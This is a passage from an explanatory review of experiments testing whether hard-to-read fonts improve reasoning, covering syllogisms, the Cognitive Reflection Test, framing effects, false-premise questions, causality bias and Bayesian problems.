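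| Correct answers on the two original syllogisms | Normal print | Hard-to-read print |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton, 2007 (41 people) | 43% | 64% |
| English-speaking laboratories, 2018 (2,580 people) | 42% | 40% |
| All participants, 2018 (6,935 people) | 40% | 38% |

The original benefit of the hard-to-read font was 0.63 standard deviations. In the English-speaking laboratories, scores on the same syllogisms were 0.05 standard deviations lower with the hard-to-read font (95% confidence interval from 0.12 lower to 0.03 higher). The conclusion did not change when Klein and colleagues chose the medium-difficulty syllogisms separately for each sample, keeping those that between 25% and 75% of people solved.

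With normal print, people in the English-speaking laboratories did almost exactly as well as the Princeton students had. This failure therefore can't be put down to the problems being too difficult for the participants, which was the defence Alter and his co-authors had offered in 2013.

In the full sample, the two-point disadvantage of hard-to-read print was statistically significant (p = 0.039). It is too small to matter in practice and came from one of several analyses, so it is weak evidence that such print does harm.

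Collins notes that before the replication, researchers in a forecasting exercise put its chance of success at 42% in a survey and 32% in a betting market. By then, Meyer knew of one successful repetition, by Rotello and Heit in 2009, and at least four failures.

*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) reports one of the failures to reproduce the benefit. Trippas, Handley and Verde thought that earlier researchers might have measured the wrong thing. The share of correct answers depends both on how well people can tell valid arguments from invalid ones and on how readily they call any argument valid. A font could change one without the other, so they measured the two separately, but they still found no benefit.

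### Trick questions without arithmetic

People who think harder about the bat-and-ball problem may still get stuck on the arithmetic. To rule this out, Sirota and colleagues used a verbal version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one problem of this kind, Mary's father has five daughters, the first four are called Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono, and people have to name the fifth. Many say Nunu, but the answer is Mary. Anyone can find it by rereading the question, whatever their skill with numbers.

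Hard-to-read print did not help with these problems either. In a second experiment, with 311 people, Sirota and colleagues told some participants to pay attention and reflect on the questions, which substantially increased the share of correct answers.

The second experiment makes the font's failure much more informative because the instructions helped. Many people could therefore have done better by thinking more carefully, but the font did not make them do so. If the instructions had failed too, the problems might have been too hard, or the participants might already have been doing their best. A sentence of advice is also easier to add to a leaflet than an unusual typeface, and it doesn't make the rest of the leaflet harder to read.

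### Gains and losses

The title of the study by Korn and colleagues reports that a hard-to-read font reduced the framing effect, the study's main subject. In this effect, people choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. One group of participants chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group chooses between 400 people certainly dying and a one-third chance that nobody will die. The choices are identical, but people prefer the certain option more often when it is described in terms of lives saved.

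The size of the framing effect is the share of people who choose the certain option in the gain version minus the share who choose it in the loss version. If hard-to-read print makes people think more carefully, this gap should shrink. Korn and colleagues measured the gap in a laboratory experiment with 158 students and two online experiments with 271 and 732 people.

| Gap between gain and loss versions, in percentage points | Normal print | Hard-to-read print |
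|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: disease | 25 | 11 |
| Laboratory: second disease problem | 28 | 13 |
| Laboratory: computer virus | 18 | 29 |
| Laboratory: damaged paintings | 19 | 53 |
| Online, 271 people: disease | 8 | 28 |
| Online, 271 people: second disease problem | 2 | 28 |
| Online, 271 people: computer virus | 18 | 22 |
| Online, 271 people: damaged paintings | 22 | 40 |
| Online, 732 people: disease | 32 | 20 |

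The gap was larger with hard-to-read print in six of the nine comparisons. In the first two experiments, none of the differences between the fonts was reliable once Korn and colleagues corrected for testing four problems.

The evidence for a benefit comes from the last row. Korn and colleagues preregistered this experiment and chose a sample large enough to detect a ten-point change, so it deserves more weight than the others. The gap shrank by 12 points, with p = 0.044 on a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. Their Bayes factor favoured, by about 6 to 1, a model in which the font does not change the framing effect. But the method used to calculate it tends to favour simpler models when an effect is small, so this result does not rule out a slight benefit.

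When Korn and colleagues combined the data on the disease problem from all three experiments, the font had no reliable influence on the framing effect (p > 0.4). They suggested that the second experiment had been spoiled by a warning, in which participants read that the print might be hard to read and that they should not enlarge it. If the 2007 theory is right, readers who know that the print is causing the difficulty should no longer think the problem itself is hard.

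A 2007 study by Novemsky and colleagues provides some independent support for this idea. In it, 17% of people put off choosing between two cordless phones when the descriptions were easy to read, compared with 41% when they were hard to read. The figure for hard-to-read descriptions fell to 16% when the experimenter mentioned that the print might be difficult to read.

But a warning should only remove the benefit, and in the second experiment by Korn and colleagues the gaps were larger with hard-to-read print on every problem. A warning also can't explain the laboratory results for the computer virus and damaged paintings problems, where there was none. Korn and colleagues came up with the explanation after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment that varies the warning.

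The gap can also shrink without better thinking. In the largest experiment, the share choosing the certain option fell from 68% to 62% in the gain version and rose from 36% to 42% in the loss version. Both shares moved towards 50%, as would happen if some people found the text tiresome and chose at random. However, Korn and colleagues included a control problem in which one option was better on average, and people chose that option about equally often in both fonts, which counts against this explanation.

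### Questions with a false premise

Hard-to-read print has helped most clearly when people had to notice that something was wrong. In 2008, Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. When the question was easy to read, 7% noticed the mistake, compared with 40% when it was hard to read.

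This looks like the sort of check that the 2007 theory predicts. But nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the scale of *Many Labs 2*, and the effects of fonts on the Cognitive Reflection Test and on syllogisms had also looked large at first. Song and Schwarz thought that hard-to-read print helps only when the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, and can do harm when that answer is right.

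Díaz-Lago and Matute (2019), in *A hard to read font reduces the causality bias*, studied how people come to see a cause where there is none. In a typical experiment of this kind, participants see the records of many patients, some of whom took a medicine, and judge how well it works. The usual measure of the true relation is

Δp = p(recovery | medicine) − p(recovery | no medicine)

If 75% of patients recover with the medicine and 75% recover without it, Δp is zero and the medicine is useless. People often still believe it works, particularly if many patients take it and many recover. Díaz-Lago and Matute gave people such a task and found that this error was weaker in those who read it in a hard-to-read font than in those who read it in an easy one.

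Of the successful font experiments, this one is the most relevant to Bayesian reasoning, because people who ignore the recovery rate without the medicine make much the same mistake as people who ignore the healthy women with a positive mammogram. But participants in the causality task only have to judge the strength of a relation, so they can improve without doing calculations.

In four studies, Tracy, Porot and colleagues showed people statements that sound deep but mean nothing. Overall, people rated them as less profound when the font was hard to read. The researchers found little evidence that the effect depended on whether someone tended to think analytically.

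Hard print may have produced these results by making people a little more doubtful about everything, which is a simpler explanation than careful thought. People tend to trust text that is easy to read. For example, they more often accept simple statements about geography as true when the colours of the letters and background make reading easy. Someone who is more doubtful will give lower ratings to a useless medicine and an empty statement, and so will look more accurate.

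To tell whether hard-to-read fonts improve judgment or only make people more doubtful, researchers need to include medicines that work and statements that make sense. Careful readers should still rate these highly, while readers who are only more doubtful would rate them lower. The mammogram problem could have the same ambiguity. If a hard-to-read font just made people lower their estimates from 80% to 60%, they would get closer to the correct 7.8% without using the base rate. Lowering their estimates would make their answers worse if the correct answer were 90%.

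### Could more effort help with Bayesian problems?

Even if a hard-to-read font reliably made people try harder, it would improve Bayesian reasoning only if lack of effort caused some of the errors. Experiments in which people are paid for correct answers test this more directly, because money gives them a stronger reason to try than any font could.

In the 2017 meta-analysis, people scored higher with both natural frequencies and probabilities when their pay depended on correct answers. Scores rose by about twice as many percentage points with natural frequencies, but the odds of a correct answer rose by about the same factor in both formats: 2.6 with natural frequencies and 2.4 with probabilities. This may partly explain why Brase found a benefit mainly with natural frequencies, while Ferguson and Starmer found one with both. If only 3% of people can solve a problem stated in probabilities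 without payment, multiplying their odds by 2.4 raises the figure to about 7%, and an experiment with 50 people in each group would usually be too small to detect the difference. The factors are rough because they come from comparing different studies.

So effort seems to matter, but even people paid for accuracy failed about four in five problems when the numbers were given as probabilities. Most of them probably did not know what to do with the numbers. The few medical students who solved such problems from a text alone typically needed ten minutes, whereas hard-to-read print added only three seconds in the experiments by Meyer and colleagues.

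Extra effort could help more with natural frequencies, because most people can do the calculation. Some of the British adults who just copied the base rate from the text might have found the right groups if they had read more slowly. But some of Johnson and Tubau's students failed to use the right denominator just after working it out, so slowing down doesn't guarantee that people will see how the groups are related.

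German readers in *Demotivated, but still attentive* (2025) were less motivated when a text was hard to read. Their minds wandered as often as with an easier text, and they understood it no better. The loss of motivation may matter more for patients, who can stop reading a leaflet, than for students in a laboratory.

According to *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font*, a meta-analysis of 25 articles with 3,135 participants found that hard-to-read fonts had no effect on recall (−0.01 standard deviations), although teachers have hoped they would make text easier to remember.

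A direct test on Bayesian problems would be easy to design. Researchers could print the same problem in natural frequencies and in percentages, each in a normal and a hard-to-read font, and add a group that is only told to reflect. They would need some problems whose correct answer is a high probability, to detect people who lower their estimates only because they have become more doubtful. They would also have to count anyone who gave up on seeing the print. The main obstacle is the number of participants. If 24% of people solve the natural frequency version in normal print, the experiment would need about 1,200 people per font to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 29% with the hard-to-read font.
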